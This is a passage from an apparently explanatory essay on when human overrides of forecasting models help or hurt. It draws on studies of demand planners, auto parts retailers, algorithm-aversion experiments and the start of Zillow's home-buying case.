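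The main one is that a more accurate forecast may not raise profit. Suppose a supplier delivers only in cases of 100. The baseline forecast is 130 units, a planner raises it to 170, and sales are 165. The override cuts the error from 35 units to 5, but the company would have ordered two cases either way. If the baseline is instead 198, the override 203 and sales 202, the error falls by only three units, but the company orders three cases instead of two. Lokad argues that a changed forecast adds value only if it leads to a different decision, and one that raises the company's returns. By this standard, the first override added no value, and the second may have lost money if the other 98 units in the extra case never sell.

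This objection is correct, and vendors aren't the only ones who make it. Foresight has published simulations by Johann Robette in which better accuracy did not guarantee a financial gain and much of the effort to improve forecasts was wasted. The retailer's forecasters had also been informally prioritizing stock over accuracy.

But profit is harder to measure. To score the override in money, the company has to estimate what it would have earned with the other order, including the sales it would have lost to an empty shelf, which nobody records. Researchers have managed this at an auto parts retailer. Vandeput defends accuracy on the grounds that profit depends on many things the forecaster doesn't control.

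Doherty's second objection is that forecast value added can't distinguish insight from luck. If marketing raises the forecast because of a new slogan and sales rise, the slogan may not have caused the increase. Doherty concludes that overrides are only ever "lucky/unlucky tweaks", however long the company collects data.

The first half of this argument is right, and it is another form of the problem that nobody observes what sales would have been without an initiative. The conclusion goes too far. If the manufacturers' planners had been guessing, about half of their overrides would have gone in the right direction, but 79% of the roughly 1,700 larger downward ones did, which is too many to be luck. The planners may have been wrong about why sales would fall, but they were good at predicting that they would, and a company can use those predictions without being sure of the cause.

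Doherty's arguments about small samples and gaming are stronger. One department can easily look good for a few months, and a sales team that knows its score depends on visible contributions has a reason to make unnecessary changes. Doherty also cites the earlier version of the 147,000-forecast study, which supports the view that many overrides have little basis. Even so, Doherty would keep forecast value added as a one-off test to show overconfident planners how often they make forecasts worse.

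Foresight printed five replies with the article. Jeff Baker, who teaches supply-chain management at MIT, called forecast value added "the gold standard for collaborative forecasting". Marina Sologubova called it relevant and valuable, and Igor Gusakov wrote an "apologia" for it. Stefan de Kok and Vandeput discussed how to use it properly.

Baker expanded on the case in a debate that Lokad hosted in January 2025. Companies have to plan production months ahead, and sales and marketing staff know things that the planners don't. Before accepting a number from them, Baker would have them state their assumptions, say whether the information is new to the model, and describe what would have to happen for the forecast to come true. The company would check those assumptions the following month. For example, if sales staff keep forecasting too high because they don't trust the warehouse to have enough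 stock, the company can deal with that distrust.

Baker also gave a dollar value for accuracy, from an Institute of Business Forecasting survey of eight consumer-goods companies. For every billion dollars of revenue, a 1% reduction in forecast error saved $1.7 million through less excess stock, fewer discounts and similar savings, and about another $1 million through fewer lost sales and rush orders. The sample is small, and the average doesn't contradict the example of the cases of 100, because better accuracy can save a company money overall even if many individual overrides change nothing.

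Lokad's chief executive, Joannes Vermorel, agreed in the debate that people in sales and marketing have useful information, but objected to their adding it after the model has made its forecast. He wanted them to give it to a specialist, who would write it into the algorithm. That makes sense for anything that recurs, such as the effect of a promotion, and Baker had no objection to automating inputs that prove valuable. It makes less sense for a one-off event, such as a customer cancelling an order, because the month may end before a specialist has changed the code.

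## An auto parts retailer whose managers could overrule the model

At some auto parts retailers, a model recommends which parts each store should stock, and managers can overrule it. An override directly reverses the decision on whether to stock a part, so researchers can ask whether overrides led to better decisions and whether they made money.

Choi, Forker and colleagues (2022) studied the records of a US auto parts retailer in *Human in the Loop*. They later summarised their results for practitioners in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* (2024). The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for only about 25,000. A model uses data about the parts and stores to predict which parts are most likely to sell in each of several thousand locations. A handful of managers can override its recommendations.

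### How the researchers judged an override

In the one product category that Choi and colleagues studied, managers overrode the model about 48% of the time. Sales would be a poor test of these overrides because a store can't sell a part it doesn't stock, so the researchers judged them by the model's own later estimates. According to AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024), an override counted as good if it anticipated a change in the model's estimate of how likely the part was to sell within three months.

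Suppose the model gives a part a 5% chance of selling and recommends not stocking it, but a manager stocks it anyway (the figures are invented). If the model's estimate later rises to 12%, the override was right, because the manager had noticed something the earlier estimate didn't reflect. If the estimate stays at 5% or falls, the manager should have followed the recommendation.

By this test, managers made the right decision in 53% of cases. In about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved, and in 38% they overrode one they probably should have accepted. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Combining these figures with the 48% override rate gives a rough breakdown of all the decisions.

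| | Override needed | No override needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrode the model | 10% | 38% |
| Manager accepted the recommendation | 10% | 42% |

Managers overrode about half of the recommendations that needed changing (10 out of 20) and about half of those that didn't (38 out of 80). They did about as well as if they had tossed a coin, whereas accepting every recommendation would have made them right about 80% of the time.

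That verdict is much harsher than the researchers' own, and the test may make the managers look worse than they were. A manager might know that a local taxi firm has just bought 40 cars of the same make. If the model has no data on the taxi firm, its estimate may not rise until long after the manager has stocked the right parts, and the test would count the override as a mistake.

The test can also overrate managers' decisions. When a manager takes a part off the shelf, that store stops selling it. If the model learns from the store's sales, its estimate for the part may fall for that reason alone, making the removal look correct.

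A correct prediction can still lose money. Say a sale earns 30 and keeping the part in stock for three months costs 2.50. Stocking it pays only if the chance of a sale in that time is above about 8%. A manager who stocks the part just before the estimated chance rises from 2% to 5% has predicted the change correctly, but the store can still expect to lose money.

### New parts and volatile demand

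Choi and colleagues found that, for new parts and parts with volatile demand, managers anticipated changes in the chance of a sale better than the model did. The model had less useful information in these cases, because a new part has little or no sales history and past sales are a poor guide when demand is volatile.

They also overrode the model more often in those situations, but only slightly. The odds of an override, meaning the probability of an override divided by the probability of no override, were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with steady demand. If managers overrode 48% of the recommendations for five-year-old parts, they would override about 50% for new ones. If they overrode 48% for parts with steady demand, they would override about 49% for parts with volatile demand.

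The researchers take this as a sign that managers can tell when the model is weak, even without an explicit measure of its performance. The differences go in the right direction, but managers overrode half of the recommendations for new parts and 48% of those for old ones, so they were hardly limiting overrides to the cases where they help.

AICPA & CIMA report that generalists, such as sales managers, made better overrides than specialists whose main job was planning stock. Seniority, competence and length of service made no difference. Their explanation is that generalists had more contact with people outside the company, including the owners of independent stores, and picked up local knowledge that the model did not have.

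### What the store owners wanted

The retailer has both company-owned stores and independent ones, whose owners had their own money at stake. Managers overrode the model about equally often for each type. Only 7% of the overrides for company stores were downward, meaning that the manager chose not to stock a part the model had recommended, compared with 37% for independent stores.

Managers told the researchers that independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. Their suspicion is understandable, because if an owner has to buy the stock, the retailer earns something from the part before any customer wants it.

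Choi and colleagues conclude that the downward overrides made stocking decisions worse, because managers were often leaving out parts that probably would have sold. This is a different problem from the optimism behind the demand planners' harmful upward overrides, since these managers may have known perfectly well that a part would sell.

This finding has become more prominent as the paper has developed. In January 2022, the researchers presented a version called *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, which compared the strengths of people and models and warned that analysts tend to go along with the views of those who evaluate them. The latest version, *The Role of the Human in the Loop*, mentions franchise agency costs in its subtitle. Agency costs are the losses that arise when people who act on a company's behalf have interests of their own.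 Choi (2026) listed this version in April as submitted to the Journal of Accounting Research.

The newer version adds detail that supports the pressure explanation. Managers were less likely to stock parts for smaller owners, who had stronger reasons to keep stock low, and for owners who were better placed to influence them. In a few cases the owners overrode the model themselves, and they understocked even more than the managers did. The managers were therefore only partly giving in to the owners, and removing the managers but not the owners from the process would have made the understocking worse.

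The researchers suggest consignment as one remedy, where the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it. This gives the owner less reason to refuse a part that might sell. But the retailer then bears the cost of unsold stock, so owners might become too willing to accept parts.

### An experiment on the right to override

Unlike the evidence above, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) directly measures how overrides affected profit at an auto parts retailer.

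The retailer had a tool that flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and each part's history. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The company wanted to know whether the buyers were acting out of pride or had knowledge that the tool lacked.

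For each part in the experiment, the retailer randomly chose about 15% of the stores where the tool had flagged it. It followed the tool in those stores, ignoring any override, and followed the buyer in the rest. If the tool flagged a water pump in 100 stores, for example, the retailer would remove the pump from about 15 of them whatever the buyer thought, and let the buyer decide for the others.

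The trial ran for 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts. Buyers made the decision for any part the tool had flagged in fewer than 30 stores, so the main comparison covers about 4,400 parts. Profit included the cost of holding stock, which the company put at 25% of what it had paid for the part.

On average, overrides reduced profit on the parts in the experiment by 5.77%. Those parts were already weak sellers, so the effect on the whole company's profit would have been much smaller.

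Overrides raised profit by more than 23% on growth-stage parts (those new to the market) but lowered it on mature and declining ones, which make up most car parts.

The gain from overrides on new parts is more certain statistically than the average loss. When Kesavan and Kushwaha assumed a holding cost of 30% instead of 25%, the average loss was only about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold of 2. The loss on mature parts also fell a little short of that threshold. The gain on new parts was still about 3.5 times its standard error, and the loss on declining parts was almost four times. A retailer could therefore be fairly confident about letting buyers override the tool on new parts and about following the tool on declining ones, but less sure about mature parts.

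George Mason University gives a convincing reason why buyers did well with new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, so an independent retailer sees few of those sales. The dealerships buy from manufacturers such as Bosch, which also supply the retailer. A supplier can therefore know that a part is starting to fail in large numbers before the retailer's data shows it. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about such things all the time.

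This is private information in the strict sense, and a buyer can get it with a phone call. But a supplier also wants its parts on the shelf, so the buyer has to discount some of what it says, as the other retailer's managers should have done with what store owners told them. The 23% gain suggests that buyers did this well enough for new parts.

### Random overrides and chosen ones

Overrides are usually hard to score because nobody observes what would have happened without them. The experiment gets around this because chance decided which stores ignored the buyers, so the two groups should have been alike on average in their customers, size and local cars. If the same part then earned more in one group, the overrides are the likely cause.

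Choi and colleagues had no such comparison, because managers chose which recommendations to override. Generalists may have made better overrides because they had better information, or because demand for their parts was easier to predict. Independent stores might also differ from company stores in ways that would justify some of the extra downward overrides, even without complaints from owners. The researchers checked the quality of the overrides as well as their direction, which makes pressure from owners the more plausible explanation. Proving it would take something like an experiment in which managers didn't know who owned the store.

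But the records cover much that the experiment missed. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested only overrides in which a buyer kept a part that the tool wanted to remove. They could not have found the opposite kind, in which managers left out parts to please store owners. The records also include the 10% of cases in which managers should have stepped in and didn't, which an experiment can't detect by switching overrides off.

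The experiment also doesn't quite show what would happen if a retailer abolished overrides. Buyers kept the final say in most stores, so they still had a reason to talk to suppliers. If they lost the final say everywhere, they might stop, and the company would lose information it also uses to choose new products or negotiate prices.

Both studies found that people added value for new products, and the experiment makes that conclusion fairly strong. The evidence on volatile demand and on pressure from store owners comes only from the records. Both studies describe an unnamed American chain with thousands of stores, possibly the same one. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence about auto parts retailers in general.

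### Letting buyers change the forecast

Vermorel argued that people should contribute what they know before the algorithm decides, rather than override it afterwards. A second experiment tested something close to this. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let buyers at an American spare parts chain change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to decide on stock, but the buyers could not overrule its decision. This raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

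The gap of about 11 percentage points between the two results is not a reliable measure of how much more changing the input helps than overriding the output, because the experiments covered different parts. The first covered only parts that a tool had flagged as poor sellers, while the second also included many that sold well, and buyers may have had more to contribute on those. A fair test would give buyers both kinds of control over the same parts.

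The second experiment covered 17,476 parts and 24 buyers, and nearly all the gain from the buyers' changes came from the parts that had earned the most gross margin the previous year. According to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, the top tenth of parts by that measure accounted for 66% of the total gain, and the top fifth for 97%. Changes to lower-ranked parts mostly made no difference, and for some of those parts they reduced profit. Buyers also helped more with new parts and with parts from large suppliers.

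The researchers attribute the pattern to buyers' motivation, opportunity and ability. Buyers have more reason to take care over a part that earns a lot, more room to improve a forecast when the software has little history, and better information when the supplier is large. The effects of motivation and ability are hard to separate from other differences between the parts, because the experiment randomised only whether buyers could change a forecast.

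The appendix also shows why useful information is not enough to make a forecast more accurate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the software's forecast and $\eta$ the change that a buyer makes to it. The variance of the final error, which measures how widely the errors are spread, is

$$\text{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \text{var}(\varepsilon) + \text{var}(\eta) + 2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

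The second term is always positive unless buyers make the same change to every forecast, so their changes add some noise. The covariance in the third term is negative if buyers tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. To reduce the overall spread, it has to be negative enough to outweigh the noise:

$$\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{var}(\eta)$$

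In the experiment, the buyers' changes added 2,361 to the variance, and the covariance was −2,065. The net effect was 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,770, so the changes made the forecasts more accurate. If the covariance had been −1,000, the buyers would still have had real information, but their changes would have made the forecasts less accurate.

Accuracy and profit did not always improve together, as Doherty had argued about forecast value added. Buyers' changes raised profit more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much the changes improved accuracy. A company that scored its buyers only on forecast error would have missed the difference in profit.

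The results suggest asking buyers to concentrate on new parts and on the few that earn the most. But buyers left to themselves changed the forecasts for 82% of established parts in the higher-earning half and 79% of those in the lower-earning half, although only the changes in the higher-earning half raised profit.

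## Experiments on why people override and whether understanding the model helps

It's usually hard to tell from company records why people override models as often as the spare-parts buyers did, because the records don't show what each person knew at the time. In an experiment, researchers can control what information the participants and the model get, and who may change the model's forecasts. Most participants are students or online workers who can earn a small bonus, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in a finance department.

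### Losing confidence in a model that makes mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is named for its finding that people give up on a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school's admissions officer. They received eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the applicant's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made its forecasts from the same facts. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups for a practice round of 15 applicants. One group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the last skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts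 or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten applicants.

The model missed by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But participants who had seen its forecasts were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 in the group that skipped practice and 2.5 in the group that saw only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

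The same thing happened when the model was far better than the participants. About 1,450 people online forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half of theirs. Those who had seen it perform still chose it less often. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model win the practice round, yet the groups that saw both were among the least likely to choose it. (Counting only the people who saw the model win, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test it.)

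People may be hoping for a perfect forecast, which they think a person can make and a model can't. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes a later experiment in which people became less sensitive to additional error as errors grew, which fits this idea. Suppose a model always misses by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. The model has the smaller average error, 4 against 5, but someone hoping for a perfect forecast could get one only from the person.

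These results suggest that running two forecasts side by side to win people over could backfire, because staff will see every mistake the model makes. At ChemCo, though, the comparison seemed to make people more willing to accept the model. One possible reason is that missing revenue by 2% doesn't make a model look bad, whereas missing by 22 percentiles does, even when the model beats the human forecast. Whose forecast the model would replace probably matters too. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast than when it was their own. A CFO may therefore accept a model more easily than the country team that used to make the forecast.

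In the experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. This is compatible with the 2015 paper on algorithm aversion, because most of Dietvorst's participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. Algorithm aversion therefore doesn't mean a general dislike of algorithms, although *Algorithm Appreciation* points out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as if it did.

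### What permission to adjust achieves

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. Participants forecast the percentiles of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between the model's forecasts and their own. Some of those who chose the model could change its forecasts within limits.

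| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

(The laboratory study also had a group that received the model's forecasts and could use them however it liked.)

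A change of 2 percentiles can't reduce an average error of 17.5 by much, so people seem to have wanted some control and been satisfied with a little. Those who could change a forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by only 5.0 on average, and those who could change it by up to 2 changed it by only 1.3.

The groups that could make changes also forecast more accurately, but this doesn't mean that their changes improved the model's forecasts. They had no private information, and they did better because more of them used the model. Suppose the model's average error is 10, an unaided person's is 16, and the model's after a person has adjusted it is 11 (invented figures). With the laboratory study's shares, the average errors are

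$$\text{no changes allowed: } 0.32 \times 10 + 0.68 \times 16 \approx 14.1$$

$$\text{changes allowed: } 0.76 \times 11 + 0.24 \times 16 \approx 12.2$$

Allowing changes reduces the overall error by about 2, although each change makes the model's forecast slightly worse. If everyone had to use the model's forecast unchanged, the error would be 10.

This helps to judge Tokic's suggestion that analysts at Microsoft should be able to make small overrides. While a team can still ignore the model, harmless overrides may be worth allowing if they get the team to use it. Once the company has dropped the manual forecast and starts from the model's number, nobody needs to be persuaded to use the model as a starting point, and overrides are justified only if they improve accuracy or profit.

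In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), *Putting a human in the loop*, letting people adjust recommendations made their decisions less accurate overall. The 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and an equally accurate one from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points. Participants were less likely to step in when the recommendation was least accurate.

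The two results differ largely because participants had different alternatives to the algorithm. When Dietvorst's participants rejected the model, they used their own forecasts, which were much worse, so anything that increased the model's use improved accuracy. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the human recommendation was as good as the algorithm's, so switching to the algorithm brought no gain to offset bad adjustments. A company can tell which case is closer to its own by comparing the baseline's error with that of the old manual forecast.

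Limiting the size of overrides looks like a compromise that people will accept. In a third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the researchers assigned each of 818 people a way of using the model for the first round. People who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely. After both groups received feedback, the group that had been limited made more accurate forecasts in the next round.

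But these studies couldn't detect one drawback of limiting overrides, because the participants had no information that the model lacked. A planner who hears that a customer is leaving and taking 30% of a product's sales can't account for that with a 2% change. Large overrides at the three British manufacturers went in the right direction more often than small ones, so a tight limit would have blocked some of the best. Feddersen also cites an experiment in which overly restrictive software led people to make larger and more harmful adjustments.

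### Averaging when people should add

Even people who do know something useful often put it into the forecast in the wrong way. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people make a forecast of their own and then average it with the model's:

$$\text{final} = w \times \text{own} + (1 - w) \times \text{model}$$

The weight $w$ stays nearly the same from one forecast to the next, whether or not the person has private information. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting.

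In the example below (the figures are invented), a planner gives their own forecast a weight of 0.4. The planner has no extra information about product A, but knows that a customer will order an extra 50 units of product B. The model doesn't have that order in its data.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own forecast | 120 | 140 |
| Average, with $w = 0.4$ | 108 | 116 |
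| Model's forecast plus private information | 100 | 150 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 150 |

For product A, the planner trusted the model too little. The planner should have kept the model's forecast, and averaging adds an error of 8. For product B, the planner trusted the model too much and added only 16 instead of the full 50, so the forecast is 34 too low.

Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem, because no value of $w$ from 0 to 1 gets both A and B right. A planner who always follows the model ($w = 0$) gets A exactly right but misses B by 50. One who always ignores it ($w = 1$) misses A by 20 and B by 10.

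Splitting the planner's own forecast into parts shows why. Let $p$ be the effect of the private information and $e$ the error the planner makes in reading the data that the model also has. If the model makes the best possible use of that data, then

$$\text{own} = \text{model} + p + e$$

$$\text{override} = w \times (\text{own} - \text{model}) = w(p + e)$$

The ideal override is $p$. Averaging keeps only part of this useful information and adds part of the planner's mistake, $e$. For product B, $p$ is 50 and $e$ is −10, so averaging gives an override of 0.4 × (50 − 10) = 16.

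Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this online by showing people an algorithm's predictions and asking them to forecast demand for 20 products. Participants did tend towards a constant weight when combining their own forecasts with the algorithm's, which raised their forecast error by 20% to 61%. In a later experiment, the researchers tried to get people to stop weighing the two forecasts and depart from the algorithm only because of private information. This cut the error by 34%.

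Averaging could explain some of what planners do. Someone who has a slightly different number in mind for every product will make a small override to almost every forecast, and the food company's planners changed 92% of theirs. Small overrides would often go in the wrong direction, as they did at the manufacturers. But averaging should make informed overrides too small, so it doesn't explain why the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts about twice as much as they should have. Optimism or pressure from sales staff must have outweighed its effect.

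The formula that Fildes and Goodwin tested for correcting overrides shrinks an increase of 50 based on a signed order by as much as an increase of 50 based on a hunch, which penalises the planner who had the order.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied fact-checking and found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions when the AI was confident. They attribute this more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to a lack of confidence in the AI. If the same is true of forecasters, a company might achieve more by showing planners how their past overrides performed than by telling them how accurate the model is.

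The best policy in that research was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. The forecasting equivalent would be for planners to review only products with wide prediction intervals. This would save much time, but a model can give a narrow interval for a product whose largest customer has just cancelled, because the cancellation isn't in its data. Planners would still need a way to report such events for products they no longer review.

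### Asking for the adjustment

If people make mistakes when they combine their knowledge with the model's forecast, a company can stop asking them to do so. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking people how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for information it doesn't use, instead of asking how much the company will sell. They call the answer the private information adjustment.

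For product B, the planner's answer to the usual question is 140. Finance can see that this is 40 above the model's forecast, but can't tell that the 40 combines an order for 50 with a mistake of −10. The planner's answer to the new question is 50, the size of the order.

Estimates of a private effect also contain errors, so the advantage depends on which errors are larger. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that random error in people's judgment makes it better to ask for the adjustment. A simplified calculation shows how much better it could be. Suppose the private effects and planners' errors in reading the shared data both average zero with a standard deviation of 10, while planners' errors in estimating the private effect have a standard deviation of 5. All three quantities are independent and normally distributed, and finance gives each answer the best possible weight.

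| What finance uses | Standard deviation of the remaining error |
|---|---|
| Model only | 10.0 |
| Model and a whole new forecast | 7.5 |
| Model and an adjustment | 4.5 |

A whole forecast is therefore still a useful input, even from someone less accurate than the model, but the adjustment is more useful. The difference nearly disappears when planners can't judge the private effect well, as could easily happen with the launch of an unfamiliar product. If their errors in judging that effect have a standard deviation of 15 instead of 5, the last two figures become 8.7 and 8.3.

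This is the best experimental support for separate initiative lines. Asking a business unit for a line, such as 3.0 for a price rise, is almost the same as asking for the private information adjustment, while asking for a bottom-up forecast, such as 103.5, repeats the old question. Asking for the line also stops the unit from including its own view of the trend, which the model can probably estimate better.

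This support is limited, however. An initiative isn't always entirely private information, as with the double-counted price rise in the opening example. Private information can also include events that aren't initiatives, such as the departure of a customer, so the forecast needs lines for events as well as plans. The theory is also about random error, so it gives no reason to think that a manager who wants a lower target, or a salesperson who loves a promotion, will be more honest about an adjustment than about a whole forecast.

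If finance asks only for adjustments, it also loses the check that an independent bottom-up forecast provides. It could collect both, using the independent forecast to decide what to question and the adjustments to calculate the final forecast.

Software can also learn how to use people's judgment. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) developed Human-Guided Learning, which repeatedly adjusts the weights it gives human judgment and model predictions during training. It was more accurate than ordinary overrides, statistical corrections of human judgment, averaging the two forecasts, or giving the model the human forecast as an input. They conclude that the benefit of human judgment in demand planning depends on how a company combines it with the model. This fits the theory, but planners may find it harder to see how their adjustments affected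 the forecast.

### Showing people how the model works

Finance analysts can inspect a model with the tools described for Microsoft, but two experiments found little sign that people who understand a forecast override it more sensibly.

Feddersen compared three versions of a forecasting tool. The 230 participants who remained after exclusions were online workers in management or sales jobs, or students aiming for such jobs. Each played a product manager and reviewed 14-day forecasts for three food products, based on real Walmart sales.

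The first version showed only the model's forecast. The second also broke the forecast into parts. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, one forecast started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, for a total of about 70. The third version let people change those parts as well as the forecast itself, for instance by redrawing the yearly pattern.

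| | Forecast only | Parts shown | Parts adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Size of changes, relative to the model's total error | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Final error divided by the model's error | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

People who saw the parts made fewer and smaller changes, and the quality of their forecasts varied less. But overrides made the average forecast 5% to 8% worse with every version, and the differences in accuracy between the versions were not significant. People who could adjust the parts left more forecasts unchanged, but some of their changes were very large, because adjusting the Monday effect changes every Monday in the forecast.

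Transparency also made people less confident that they understood the model. Those who saw no explanation rated their understanding highest, so a company that chose a tool by user satisfaction would have picked the one without explanations. Those with the most control over the model rated their understanding lowest, perhaps because they had noticed how much they didn't know.

The experiment's design made overrides less likely to improve the forecasts. Participants had no private information, and they were encouraged to override even without good reason, because they earned a bonus for beating the model but lost nothing if they made its forecast worse. They did considerably improve the forecast for one product, where the graph showed that the model's forecast was plainly too low. Experienced workers may also have picked the simplest version of the tool because it took less time and so paid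 more per hour, which would bias the comparison between the tools.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated Dietvorst's test of adjustment and added an explanation of the model. Their 280 online participants forecast hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. About half first saw graphs of how each input affected the model's forecasts, such as how rentals rise and fall with temperature.

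Again, more people chose the model when they could change its forecast by up to 50 bikes (74%) than when they couldn't change it (51%). Seeing the graphs made little difference, with 64% of those who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The average error was 109 bikes with the graphs and 116 without. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably. Any benefit from the graphs in this experiment was probably small, but the result doesn't show that explanations are useless.

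Participants saw the graphs once, before they started, and the graphs described the model in general instead of explaining each forecast. Feddersen's tool did explain each forecast, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so the type of explanation can't fully account for the lack of improvement.

Balakrishnan and colleagues had better results with a much simpler kind of transparency. They told people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and forecast error fell by 25%. The most likely reason for the difference is that participants in their experiment could have private information. Someone who knows about a promotion can check the list of inputs to see whether the model uses that information too. People in the other two experiments knew nothing extra, so even if they had understood the model perfectly, they would mostly have done best to leave its forecasts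 alone. No single experiment has compared all these explanations on people with and without private information, which would settle the question.

Someone about to override a forecast may therefore find a plain note on what data the model has and lacks more useful than a graph of its seasonal pattern. For example, the note could list the promotion calendar up to June as included and customer cancellations as missing. It has to stay up to date, because if the company adds cancellations to the data and nobody changes the note, planners will start counting cancellations twice.

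A list of inputs doesn't show how good the model is, and people can underrate or overrate it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper, analyses workers who divide limited effort among many projects with an AI's help. Workers who underrate the AI put too much effort into each project, so the company gains less from a better AI. Workers who overrate it put in too little, and over some range a better AI can lead to worse results. A planner who assumes that a new model accounts for everything may stop phoning customers, and the company then loses the private information that made overrides worth allowing.

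## Zillow's home-buying business

Managers at Zillow, an American real-estate company, raised thousands of offers for homes through the pricing software, whereas the planners and buyers in the earlier cases mostly changed a model's numbers one at a time. A former analyst says the people who priced the homes could not remove the increase. Zillow closed the business in November 2021 after losing hundreds of millions of dollars, and blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices.

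No court has decided why the business failed. The most detailed account is the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the investor Jeremy Jaeger filed on behalf of Zillow's shareholders. It relies on unnamed former employees and on newspaper reports that also relied on unnamed insiders. Some of the employees and insiders may be the same people, so agreement between the two sets of sources is weaker evidence than it seems. The complaint also quotes Zillow's public statements and figures, which are stronger evidence.

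### Buying homes on a forecast

Zillow was best known for the Zestimate, its computer estimate of the current value of each of more than 100 million American homes. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes, repaired them and resold them. Rich Barton, a co-founder, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and set a goal of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. By the end of that year, Zillow was buying in 22 markets.

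According to the complaint, Zillow originally priced a home like this:

1. The Zestimate provided a starting value.
2. Human pricing experts adjusted it.
3. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.
4. Zillow made an initial offer, inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs.

Current and former employees told reporters that Zillow had hired more than 100 analysts to check the algorithm's figures against sales of similar homes.

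The third step was the hard one because Zillow had to forecast what a home would sell for after the company had closed the purchase, contractors had finished the repairs and Zillow had found a buyer. It eventually concluded that forecasting prices more than about six months ahead was too difficult, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

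Owners also know things about their homes that aren't in an algorithm's data, as Mind Matters (2021) points out. Suppose the model values two similar homes at $400,000 each, but one is worth $390,000 because of a noisy neighbour and the other is worth $410,000. The model is right on average, but if Zillow offers $400,000 for each and owners accept only offers above what their homes are worth, Zillow buys only the first home and overpays by $10,000.

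In early 2021, Zillow's chief analytics officer said that homes whose owners had rejected Zillow's offers later sold for within 1% of those offers. This comparison did not include the homes Zillow bought.

### How a small error became a loss

Zillow aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each resale and to earn its money from fees and related services such as mortgages.

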